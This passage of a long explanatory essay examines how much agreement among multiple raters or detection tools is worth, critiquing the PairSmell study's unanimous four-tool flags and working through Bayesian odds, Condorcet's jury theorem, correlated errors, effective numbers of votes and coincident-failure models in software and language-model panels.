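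One possible cause is missing data. The graph for Kudu has 514 files but only 78 dependencies, each connecting two files, so at least 358 files have none. The program that extracted the dependencies probably missed most of them, since a working storage engine is unlikely to have so few. PairSmell still produced 36 InCol flags for Kudu. Four other C and C++ projects have fewer than 2.5 dependencies per file, while every Java project has at least six. Adding more tools would not help if they all read the same incomplete graph.

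The 84.5 percent figure may arise because developers misplaced five out of six of these closely linked pairs, or because the tools optimize for something developers don't want. Modularization tools are usually designed to keep dependencies inside modules and minimize those between them. Oliveto (2016), in *Using cohesion and coupling for software remodularization*, noted that there was still no empirical evidence that developers want the balance these tools are designed to produce. PairSmell also treats each subfolder as a separate module, which contributes to the figure.

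Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that poor groupings from individual tools could make the agreed result worse, and cite their criteria for choosing four different tools as a safeguard. Using different tools helps when one makes a mistake that the others don't, but not when all four lack the same information.

### The check that found no errors

Zhong and colleagues also checked a random sample of 370 flags from the latest versions, 129 InSep and 241 InCol. Two of them examined each pair independently, and both judged every detection correct, so the reported precision is 100 percent.

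The significance of this result depends on what they meant by "correct". If they were asking whether the program had applied PairSmell's definition properly, 100 percent is a good result for the software but doesn't show whether the flagged decisions were bad. If they were asking whether the files were in the wrong place, the result is hard to believe, because finding no errors among 241 InCol flags would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 1.2 percent of such flags are false alarms.

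Yet the follow-up describes a class of InCol false alarms. Many projects have a folder where developers keep general-purpose helper files, even if the files are unrelated to each other. For example, PairSmell flags BloomCalculations and XMLUtils, which share such a folder in the database Cassandra. Zhong and colleagues recommend excluding these folders to improve accuracy. They also found that files in InCol pairs have a median of 99.5 incoming dependencies, compared with 19.5 for other pairs in the same folder. They interpret this as a sign that the files have too many responsibilities, but we would also expect helper files to have many incoming dependencies.

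The original paper gives another example of a false alarm. Many C and C++ projects by convention keep header files, which declare what a piece of code offers, in a different folder from the code itself, so an InSep flag on such a pair would be a mistake. This hardly affects this dataset, since only five InSep pairs come from C and C++ projects.

Nobody asked the projects' developers about any of these pairs. Zhong and colleagues recommend doing so by reporting flags in the projects' issue trackers and seeing whether developers agree and act on them. The follow-up did not do this either, and no independent replication or developer study seems to have appeared by December 2026. The follow-up's main result is that a model can predict PairSmell's flags from features of the source code. This helps explain what the tools respond to, but the model was trained on the flags, so its success doesn't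 show that the flags are right.

Zhong and colleagues report that the proportion of flagged pairs stayed about the same over a year, and that the share of files in InSep pairs rose from 8.87 to 10.54 percent. They take this to mean that developers did not deal with the problem effectively. But developers would also have left the files where they were if they saw no problem.

Later changes to a project can be a better test. *Detecting Software Modularity Violations* (Wong, Cai and colleagues, 2011) evaluated a method called Clio on 15 releases of Hadoop Common and 10 of Eclipse JDT, a set of Java programming tools. Clio flags differences between how parts of a system should change together, given its structure, and how they actually do. In later versions, developers recognized hundreds of the flagged cases as design problems or restructured the code.

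One could test PairSmell in a similar way by counting how often developers later moved the two files of an InSep pair into the same folder, and comparing that rate with the rate for unflagged linked pairs. The comparison is needed because developers move files for many reasons. The snapshots that Zhong and colleagues collected would be enough for a first attempt.

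## How much is agreement worth if raters err independently?

PairSmell's evaluation doesn't show how much more a flag from four tools is worth than a flag from one. If raters are conditionally independent, the difference can be calculated from the base rate of flaws and the raters' detection and false-alarm rates. In an invented case, 2 percent of items are flawed and four raters check every item. Each rater flags 70 percent of the flawed items and 10 percent of the sound ones.

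The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. The odds that an item is flawed are the probability that it is flawed divided by the probability that it is sound. Before anyone checks the item, the odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. This ratio is 0.70/0.10, or 7, so one rater's flag raises the odds to 7 to 49, or 1 to 7. That is a probability of 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent.

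A rater that does not flag the item also provides evidence. It passes 30 percent of flawed items and 90 percent of sound ones, so a pass multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.30/0.90, or one third.

Conditional independence allows us to multiply these factors together, because each verdict then adds its full weight whatever the other raters decided. If the base rate is b, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, and k of n raters flag an item, then

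odds that the item is flawed = b/(1 − b) × (d/f)ᵏ × [(1 − d)/(1 − f)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When all four raters flag an item, the odds that it is flawed are 7⁴/49, or 49 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. The next table shows how many of 100,000 items would receive each possible vote, rounded to whole items.

| Raters that flag the item | Flawed items | Sound items | Probability that the item is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
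| Four | 480 | 10 | 98% |
| Three | 823 | 353 | 70% |
| Two | 529 | 4,763 | 10% |
| One | 151 | 28,577 | 0.5% |
| None | 16 | 64,298 | 0.03% |

An item that only one of four raters flags is less likely to be flawed than an unchecked item, because the three raters that did not flag it outweigh the one that did. A report that a detector flagged an item therefore means little unless it also gives the number of other detectors that checked it.

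A narrow majority on a large panel can be no more convincing than agreement between two raters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. The majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Two advisers who agree would also be right 84.5 percent of the time, because opposing votes cancel in this symmetrical case and only the margin counts.

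### The price of unanimity

An engineer usually chooses a rule in advance, such as acting on every item with at least three flags. This group includes items with four flags, so its precision is 78 percent, compared with 70 percent for items with exactly three.

| Rule | Flaws caught | Sound items flagged | Precision at 2% base rate | Precision at 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 0.7% |
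| Any of four | 99% | 34% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| At least two | 92% | 5.2% | 26% | 1.7% |
| At least three | 65% | 0.37% | 78% | 15% |
| All four | 24% | 0.01% | 98% | 71% |

Requiring at least three of the four raters to agree works very well here, because it catches nearly as many flaws as a single rater and raises precision from 12.5 to 78 percent. Requiring all four to agree removes almost all the remaining false alarms, but misses nearly two thirds of the flaws that three of four would catch.

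Requiring unanimity misses more defects as the panel grows. The detection rate under unanimity is the product of the individual detection rates, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) sets out for medical tests. With four raters who each detect 70 percent of defects, that is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, and with eight it would be about 6 percent.

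The last column shows how much the results depend on how rare flaws are. If only 0.1 percent of items are flawed, the initial odds are 1 to 999, which lowers the odds for every verdict by a factor of about 20. Agreement by three of four raters then produces 65 correct flags and 370 false alarms per 100,000 items. Even unanimous flags are wrong 29 percent of the time. Misplaced file pairs could easily be this rare. In the average project in the PairSmell study, a base rate of 0.1 percent would already mean about 360 misplaced pairs.

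Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, turns the formula around to find how many flags in a row are needed for a given precision:

number of flags = ln(required odds / initial odds) / ln(d/f), rounded up

Precision of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1 that a flagged decision is flawed. To reach those odds, four of the raters in the example would have to agree at a base rate of 2 percent, and six at 0.1 percent. Requiring all six raters on a panel to agree would catch only 12 percent of the flaws.

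Under the formula, precision approaches 100 percent with repeated flags as long as the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. Balayla mistakenly states that the detection rate must be above 50 percent. A rater that catches 40 percent of flaws and flags 1 percent of sound items has a likelihood ratio of 40, so its flags are far stronger evidence than those in the example.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

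In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, in which an odd number of raters choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each rater is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the number of raters and approaches 1.

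For n raters, this probability is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. As n grows, the share of raters who are right settles close to p, which is more than half, so the probability approaches 1.

To see why each increase in panel size helps, suppose p is 0.7 and a panel grows from three raters to five. The two new raters can change the result only if the first three split 2 to 1. The original majority is right by one vote 44.1 percent of the time, and the new raters overturn it if both are wrong, which has a 9 percent chance. The original majority is wrong by one vote 18.9 percent of the time, and the new raters correct it if both are right, which has a 49 percent chance. The panel loses 4.0 percentage points of accuracy in the first case and gains 9.3 in the second, so its accuracy rises from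 78.4 to 83.7 percent.

Overall accuracy is a poor goal when flaws are rare, since a rater that never flags anything would judge 98 percent of the items in the example correctly. A more useful version of the theorem treats flawed and sound items separately. If each rater flags more than half of the flawed items and fewer than half of the sound ones, the majority vote of a large enough group makes almost no errors of either kind.

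Even these limits apply only to majority voting. In a large panel of independent raters like those in the example, about 70 percent would flag each flawed item and about 10 percent would flag each sound one, so any threshold between those shares would separate the two. If raters instead caught 40 percent of flaws and flagged 1 percent of sound items, a majority vote in a large panel would miss nearly every flaw, while a threshold of 20 percent would catch nearly all of them.

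Real panels can be much less accurate than the theorem predicts. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines three AI classifiers that identify speakers at city council meetings, with individual accuracies of 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 percent. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be about 94 percent accurate, but it reached only 87.7 percent, probably because all three classifiers run on the same underlying model.

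### When raters are worse than chance

Under the same theorem, if each rater is right less than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. Few raters are that inaccurate overall, but many are on some class of items. Suppose raters are right 80 percent of the time on four fifths of the items and 30 percent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 70 percent. As the panel grows, the majority becomes almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so its overall accuracy levels off at 80 percent.

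The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this problem is hard to assume away. Raters are more plausibly independent if we hold constant everything that influences them all, such as misleading evidence about a particular item. But given that misleading evidence, they are no longer more likely to be right than wrong about the item.

Repeated answers from one language model come close to a clean test of voting with independent errors, because each is a fresh random draw. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem. They show that a vote settles on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy can't rise above the share of problems on which that answer is correct. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. The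 majority vote was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for one model and 65.7 percent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent, because voting raised accuracy a great deal on a few questions. The averages alone would therefore have hidden the losses on most questions. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are little evidence about today's panels.

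Unanimous flags become much less reliable when some sound items look flawed to every rater. These might be file pairs that developers keep apart for a reason the dependency graph doesn't record. If 1 percent of sound items are like this, and each of the four raters flags them at the same 70 percent rate as real flaws, the average false-alarm rate rises only from 10 to 10.6 percent. But all four raters now flag about 245 sound items per 100,000 instead of 10, and the precision of a unanimous flag falls from 98 to 66 percent. Adding more raters of the same kind would not help, because nothing in their votes distinguishes these items from flaws.

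### Choosing a voting rule

The right rule depends on the loss from each kind of error. Acting on an item is worthwhile when the odds that it is flawed exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. For the four raters in the example, this gives the following ranges.

| Best rule | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, 2% base rate | Same, 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.02 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 8.7 |
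| At least three (majority) | 0.43 to 9 | 8.7 to 183 |
| At least two | 9 to 189 | 183 to 3,853 |
| Any | 189 to 3,969 | 3,853 to 80,919 |

Below these ranges it is best to ignore the raters' flags, and above them to inspect every item.

How bad a false alarm is depends largely on what happens after a flag. If a program changes a label whenever the panel objects, a false alarm creates a new error and may be as bad as a miss. Majority is then the best rule when 2 percent of items are flawed, and unanimity is best when 0.1 percent are. If an engineer only spends a few minutes looking at the item, a miss might be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and two flags are then enough when 2 percent of items are flawed. The "any rater flags" rule suits cases where a miss is disastrous or most items are flawed. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, it is the best rule here only if more than 79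 percent of items are flawed.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests cost-based thresholds on votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates on half the items, chose thresholds as if the models erred independently, and measured the cost of the errors on the other half. These thresholds reduced the cost by about 13 percent compared with majority voting. Accounting for the correlation between the models' errors added a much smaller improvement.

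A majority vote can also be a poor compromise when each rater finds only a few of the flaws. In *Finding SQL Injection and Cross Site Scripting Vulnerabilities*, Algaith, Nunes and colleagues (2018) ran five security tools on plugins for WordPress, a program for building websites. For SQL injection, a weakness that lets attackers insert commands into a database query, the best tool found 58.6 percent of the 647 vulnerable lines and the worst found 6 percent.

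| Rule for the five tools | Vulnerable lines caught | Sound lines flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 91.3% | 2.4% |
| Majority | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| All five | 0% | 0% |

The "any" and majority rules both have a precision of roughly 80 percent, so requiring a majority loses nine tenths of the detections with almost no gain in precision. The 91.3 percent figure is probably too high, because the list of vulnerable lines came from a public database and the tools' own confirmed findings, and so omits any vulnerability that both sources missed.

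*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that when independent raters differ in known accuracy, the best rule is a weighted vote rather than a simple count. The odds formula also weights raters, because each verdict multiplies the odds by that rater's likelihood ratio. Böttcher and colleagues give an example with three COVID-19 tests. The most specific test had a median false-alarm rate of zero in earlier studies, so an efficient rule accepts a positive result from it alone or from both of the others together. If the tests are conditionally independent, this rule catches about 85 percent of infections, compared with 69 percent for the most specific test alone.

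By the same reasoning, a PairSmell tool that makes large modules can add only weak evidence to an InSep flag. If misplaced pairs are rare, a tool that puts nearly a quarter of all file pairs in the same module has a false-alarm rate close to a quarter. Its vote can therefore multiply the odds that the flag is correct by only about 4, even if it joins every pair that developers wrongly separated.

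## What changes when raters make the same errors?

In the running example, 2 percent of items are flawed, and each of four raters flags 70 percent of the flawed items and 10 percent of the sound ones. A unanimous flag is right 98 percent of the time, but only if the raters' false alarms are independent. Suppose instead that 1 percent of sound items are flagged by all four raters. Each rater still flags 10 percent of sound items, so someone who checked the raters one at a time would notice no change.

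Of 100,000 items, 98,000 are sound, and all four raters now automatically flag 980 of them. To keep flagging 10 percent of sound items overall, each rater must flag 9.1 percent of the other 97,020, and all four will flag about 7 of those by chance. All four still flag 480 of the 2,000 flawed items. A unanimous flag is therefore right in 480 of 1,467 cases, or 33 percent.

Adding raters of the same kind does not solve the problem. A majority vote in a very large panel would catch all 2,000 flaws, but it would also flag the 980 sound items, so its precision would be 67 percent. This is a ceiling for any rule that flags the items on which all raters agree, because no rule can catch more than all the flaws. If b is the base rate and s is the share of sound items that trigger every rater, then

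highest possible precision = b / [b + (1 − b)s]

With a base rate of 0.1 percent, the ceiling is only 9 percent. With a base rate of 2 percent, it would reach 95 percent only if the raters shared a false alarm on no more than about one sound item in 930.

Raters can also miss the same flaws. Suppose all four miss the same 10 percent of flawed items, and each catches 78 percent of the rest, which keeps each rater's overall detection rate at 70 percent. The next table compares this case and the previous one with the case where raters make separate errors.

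| Rule | Flaws caught: separate errors | Flaws caught: shared misses | Precision: separate errors | Precision: shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of four | 99% | 90% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| At least two | 92% | 87% | 26% | 26% |
| At least three | 65% | 71% | 78% | 51% |
| All four | 24% | 33% | 98% | 33% |

Raters that miss the same flaws also tend to catch the same flaws, so they unanimously flag more of them. The drawback is that all of them miss 204 flaws instead of 16. No panel of such raters can catch more than 90 percent of the flaws, whatever its size.

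Raters have a shared blind spot when they make the same error on a class of items. Shared false alarms do the most damage to strict rules, while shared misses do the most damage to lenient ones. PairSmell requires all four of its tools to agree, so its precision depends mainly on how often they all raise the same false alarm.

### From correlation to joint errors

Researchers usually describe shared errors with a correlation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two raters. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a share p₁p₂ of the items. The amount by which the actual share exceeds p₁p₂ is the covariance of the errors. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two raters' errors, √[p₁(1 − p₁)] and √[p₂(1 − p₂)], gives the error correlation r. Rearranging that definition gives

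share of items on which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two language models that both accept a false claim. They also give the Fréchet limits, which bound the joint error when only the two error rates are known:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ share on which both are wrong ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

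The upper limit applies when the more accurate rater errs only where the other does. In the example, one rater is wrong 10 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5 percent of items, but they could both be wrong on as many as 5 percent. In that worst case, the less accurate rater would expose none of the other's errors, compared with 90 percent under independence. The correlation would be only 0.69, because errors with different rates can't be perfectly correlated.

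A given correlation between raters' errors increases their joint error rate by a larger factor when the raters are more accurate. For two raters with the same error rate p, the formula simplifies to p² × [1 + r(1 − p)/p]. If r is 0.1 and each rater is wrong 30 percent of the time, the chance that both are wrong rises from 9 to 11.1 percent. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time, it rises about elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.11 percent.

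In the example with shared false alarms, two raters both flag 1.82 percent of the sound items, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. The correlation between their false alarms is therefore (0.0182 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.09. This small correlation accompanied the drop in precision from 98 to 33 percent.

### The effective number of votes

For a larger panel, the usual summary is the effective number of votes. Record each rater's error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, so that the average is the share of the panel that is wrong. If there are k raters, each error has variance v, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of that average is

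v × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With n independent raters the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the Kish formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective number of votes n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

As the panel grows, n approaches 1/r but can never exceed it.

| Error correlation | 4 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
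| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The nine model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes were worth about as much as 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The formula assumes that all pairs of raters are about equally correlated and that every vote has the same weight. Consider a panel with three copies of one program and one unrelated program. The average correlation is 0.5, so the formula gives 1.6 votes, but counting the three copies as one rater gives two independent votes. To check the assumption of equal correlations, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation table, which measures how far the whole panel errs together, and again gets 2.2. For the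 panel with three copies, this calculation would give 1.3, and the difference from 1.6 would reveal the unequal correlations.

Even when its assumptions hold, the Kish formula measures how much the panel's average vote varies, not how often all the raters are wrong together. For sound items in the running example, it gives 3.1 effective votes. But one independent flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by 7, while a unanimous flag from these four raters multiplies them by only 24, about as much as 1.6 independent flags would. Using the formula to judge a unanimous flag in this example would therefore greatly overstate the evidence for a flaw.

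### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The co-failure rate is the share of items on which every rater is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate for three or more raters. The proof uses three raters who are each wrong on half the items. Every pair is independent, so any two are both wrong on 25 percent of items. The next table shows three ways this can happen.

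| Raters that are wrong | Never all wrong | Fully independent | Often all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| One | 0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Two | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |

In the first case, two raters err independently, each half the time, and the third is wrong whenever exactly one of them is wrong. In the last case, the third is wrong whenever the first two are both wrong or both right. Comparing the raters two at a time cannot distinguish the three cases, but a majority vote would be wrong 75 percent of the time in the first, 50 percent in the second and 25 percent in the last.

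Raters who are wrong half the time are useless in practice, but the same ambiguity affects realistic ones. In the running example, suppose that 17 percent of sound items are somewhat confusing, but none automatically triggers all four raters. Each rater independently flags 30 percent of the confusing items and 5.9 percent of the other sound items. Each rater's false-alarm rate is still 10 percent and the correlation still 0.09, but all four raters now flag only about 136 sound items, so the precision of a unanimous flag is 78 percent instead of 33.

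The difference grows with the size of the panel. Chen describes a "common shock" model, in which all raters err together on a share π of items and err independently at rate α on the rest. With m raters, the co-failure rate is

π + (1 − π)αᵐ

As more raters are added, the second term shrinks toward zero, but π stays the same. In the shared false-alarm example, π is 1 percent of sound items and α is 9.1 percent. If the correlation instead comes from many moderately confusing items, as in the example with 78 percent precision, the co-failure rate keeps falling toward zero.

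As in the common shock, all the raters on a real panel can fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1 percent. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of language models but fell further below the observed rate as the pool grew. Seventeen problems are too few to measure the excess precisely, and Chen's 90 percent interval for the ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate runs from 1.7 to 3.4.

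The co-failure rate also limits any voting rule that always picks an answer some rater gave, because the rule's accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus that rate. But a low co-failure rate doesn't guarantee an accurate majority. Suppose three raters are never all wrong on the same item, but each pair is wrong together on a different 5 percent of items. Each rater is then wrong on 10 percent of items, and the majority is wrong on 15 percent.

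### Items that are hard for everyone

Raters can make the same errors without communicating or copying, because some items are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed this idea for systems in which several teams separately write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon contradicted engineers' hope that programs written separately would fail independently.

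Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programs that teams might have written. In terms of raters, let θ be the share of all possible raters that would err on a particular item. Two raters drawn at random from this population both err on that item with probability θ². Averaging over all items gives

probability that both are wrong = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint error rate we would expect if the raters erred independently, and the variance is the extra joint error. The variance is zero only if every item is equally difficult.

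Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin shows tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the condition is picked at random and both coins are tossed, each shows tails half the time overall. But they both show tails together 26 percent of the time (half of 16 percent plus half of 36 percent), not 25 percent, because one coin's result is a clue to the condition.

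The effect is much larger when errors are rare and concentrated on a few items. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every program handles the same 99 percent of inputs correctly, and 10 to 70 percent of programs fail on each of the remaining inputs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen programs both fail 0.37 percent of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

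Even modest differences in difficulty between inputs can increase the number of programs needed for high reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than 10 percent of programs to fail, and a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote of five programs fails about 100 times less often, but an engineer who assumed independent failures would expect it to fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion runs would take 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

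Larger panels can also do worse when more than half of the population errs on some items. Eckhardt and Lee give a case in which the failure rate falls as programs are added, up to seven, and then rises. They show that a majority is, on average, at least as reliable as one program if no more than half of the population fails on any input.

The model assumes that raters are drawn independently from one population and that their errors on any given item are independent. Its results are averages over that population, so a particular pair of raters may have no errors in common. The model is also hard to use for prediction, because estimating θ for an item requires many raters from the same population. Repeated answers from one language model are an exception, because a researcher can collect enough of them to estimate θ.

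### Raters with different strengths

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to raters that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each item, θ_A and θ_B, so the joint error becomes

probability that both are wrong = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the items that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two raters will be wrong together less often than independent raters would be.

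*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied this to people looking for faults in code. Two simulated railway signalling programs each contained eight planted faults. In the analysis, 27 students read the code and 36 tested the running program. On the second program, 94 percent of testers but only 15 percent of code readers missed one fault. About 80 percent of code readers but only 28 percent of testers missed two others.

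| Share of faults that both would miss | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if difficulties were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On the second program, the combination did better than independence would predict. On the first, it did slightly worse than that, but still better than two people using the same method. Each program had only eight faults, so one or two different faults could have reversed either result. Each student used only one method, so the figures for pairs were calculated from the individual miss rates.

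These figures favor diverse raters when one rater's detection is enough, but similar raters detect more when all must agree. On the second program, two code readers would both find 37 percent of the faults, while a code reader and a tester would both find only 25 percent. If an engineer requires unanimity, diversity helps when the raters raise different false alarms, which this experiment did not measure. For PairSmell, combining tools that wrongly flag different pairs would improve precision, but combining tools that find different flaws would lose most of their correct detections.

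Diversity doesn't always improve a majority vote. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that when two of three programs must be right, three programs written with different methods can do worse than three written with the same method, even if the methods are equally reliable on average. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best methods in that case.

### Raters that see the same evidence

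Raters can make the same errors because of varying difficulty, which depends on the items and the population of raters. They can also make the same errors because they receive the same information. Jurors don't see the crime, but they all see the same testimony and exhibits. If that evidence points to the wrong person, even careful and independent jurors will tend to convict that person.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that the truth influences the evidence and the evidence influences the votes. Condorcet's theorem leaves out the evidence. They note that his independence assumption requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In their model, the votes are independent only given the evidence.

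They prove that as the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading in 5 percent of cases, even a very large jury will be wrong in about 5 percent of cases. Depending on how much certainty the law demands, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

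The result holds only if jurors interpret the evidence separately, each is more likely than not to interpret it correctly, and none has additional information. PairSmell's tools meet the last condition because all four read the same dependency graph.

New evidence is therefore more useful than another rater with the same blind spot. Suppose a fifth rater in the shared false-alarm example also flags an item that the first four flagged. If it shares their blind spot, the probability that the item is flawed falls from 33 to 26 percent. If it uses different evidence and makes its errors independently, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, the probability rises to 77 percent. For modularization tools, such evidence could come from the words in the code or from developers who know why the files are apart.

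### When unanimity is too good to be true

When four raters have flagged a flaw, a fifth flag can make it less likely that the flaw is real. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) explains this with a hidden failure state, a rare condition that makes every rater give the same verdict whether or not the flaw exists. As unanimous verdicts accumulate, the failure state becomes a better explanation for them than a real flaw.

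"Too good to be true: when overwhelming evidence fails to convince" begins with the example of a Roman pot found in Britain, which may have been made there or in Italy. A chemical test for British clay is wrong 30 percent of the time, so archaeologists repeat it. But 1 percent of pots come from workshops that added the tested chemical, and those pots test positive 90 percent of the time regardless of origin. Confidence that the pot is British starts at 50 percent, peaks at about 95 percent after five positive tests, and falls back toward 50 percent as more tests come back positive.

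The running example behaves the same way, as the next table shows.

| Number of raters, all of which flag the item | Probability of a flaw: separate errors | Probability of a flaw: shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 33% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 19% |
| 13 | Over 99.9% | 1.9% |

When 13 raters all flag an item, it is slightly less likely to be flawed than an item that nobody has checked. The probability falls below the base rate, rather than levelling off there as it would in the pot example, because the failure state here affects only sound items.

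When raters share false alarms, an item can therefore be more likely to be flawed if one rater doesn't flag it. With four raters, an item with exactly three flags is flawed 76 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for an item with all four. The missing flag shows that the item isn't one of those that cause a false alarm in every rater.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. They estimate from earlier experiments that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They assume that 1 percent of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence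 of guilt than three.

Gunn and colleagues also discuss the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant whom all its judges voted to condemn. The Talmud's explanation is that the court had to postpone the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also had a sound statistical basis. By their figures, if 1 percent of trials are biased, a defendant whom all 23 judges vote to condemn has only about a 59 percent chance of being guilty. They chose the strength of the bias arbitrarily and acknowledge that judges who talk to one another don't vote independently, so the example shows only that such a rule can make sense.

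Unanimity lowers confidence only if raters flag items in the blind spot more reliably than they flag real flaws. Suppose each rater flags a real flaw with probability d and an item in the blind spot with probability h. Each additional unanimous flag multiplies the odds of a real flaw, relative to the blind spot, by d/h. In the running example, d is 0.7 and h is 1, so the odds fall with every flag. In the previous section's example, each rater flagged misleading items 70 percent of the time, the same rate as real flaws, so the ratio was 1 and the precision of unanimous flags would level off at 67 percent. If raters flagged misleading items less often than real flaws, enough unanimous flags would distinguish the two.

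The mere possibility of this reversal is not a good reason to discard unanimous flags. In the running example, four flags are better evidence than three as long as the raters share a false alarm on fewer than about 0.2 percent of sound items. The vote counts alone can't show whether a panel meets that condition. With shared false alarms, the four raters would agree on 1,467 items instead of the expected 490. They would produce the same counts if the extra items were obvious flaws that no rater could miss, and unanimous flags would then be right more than 99 percent of the time. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to inspect a sample of the items and find out which are flawed.

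## Do separately built software tools agree, and do they fail separately?

Researchers can run several tools on the same code and measure how often they agree, or run several programs on inputs with known answers and count how often more than one is wrong.

### Tools that flag different files

Technical debt is code that is not quite right and makes later maintenance more expensive. In *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools*, Lefever and colleagues (2021) ran six analysis tools on 14,795 files from ten Java projects. For each project, they listed the 20 worst files by each tool's measures, then counted how many files the lists shared.

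The tools disagreed even about the length of a file. For one file, three of them counted 5,991, 6,301 and 13,533 lines of code, although the file has 7,631 lines of text. They also disagreed about cycles, in which files depend on one another in a circle. In the database HBase, Designite, DV8 and Structure101 found 371, 521 and 656 files in cycles. One reason is that DV8 and Structure101 count dependencies between files differently. PairSmell's tools share one dependency graph, so differences in counting dependencies can't make them disagree.

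The next table compares the 20 files that each of three tools ranks as most complex. One of the tools, SCC, is a simple program that counts lines and branches. In projects of this size, two random lists of 20 files would share about 0.4 files on average.

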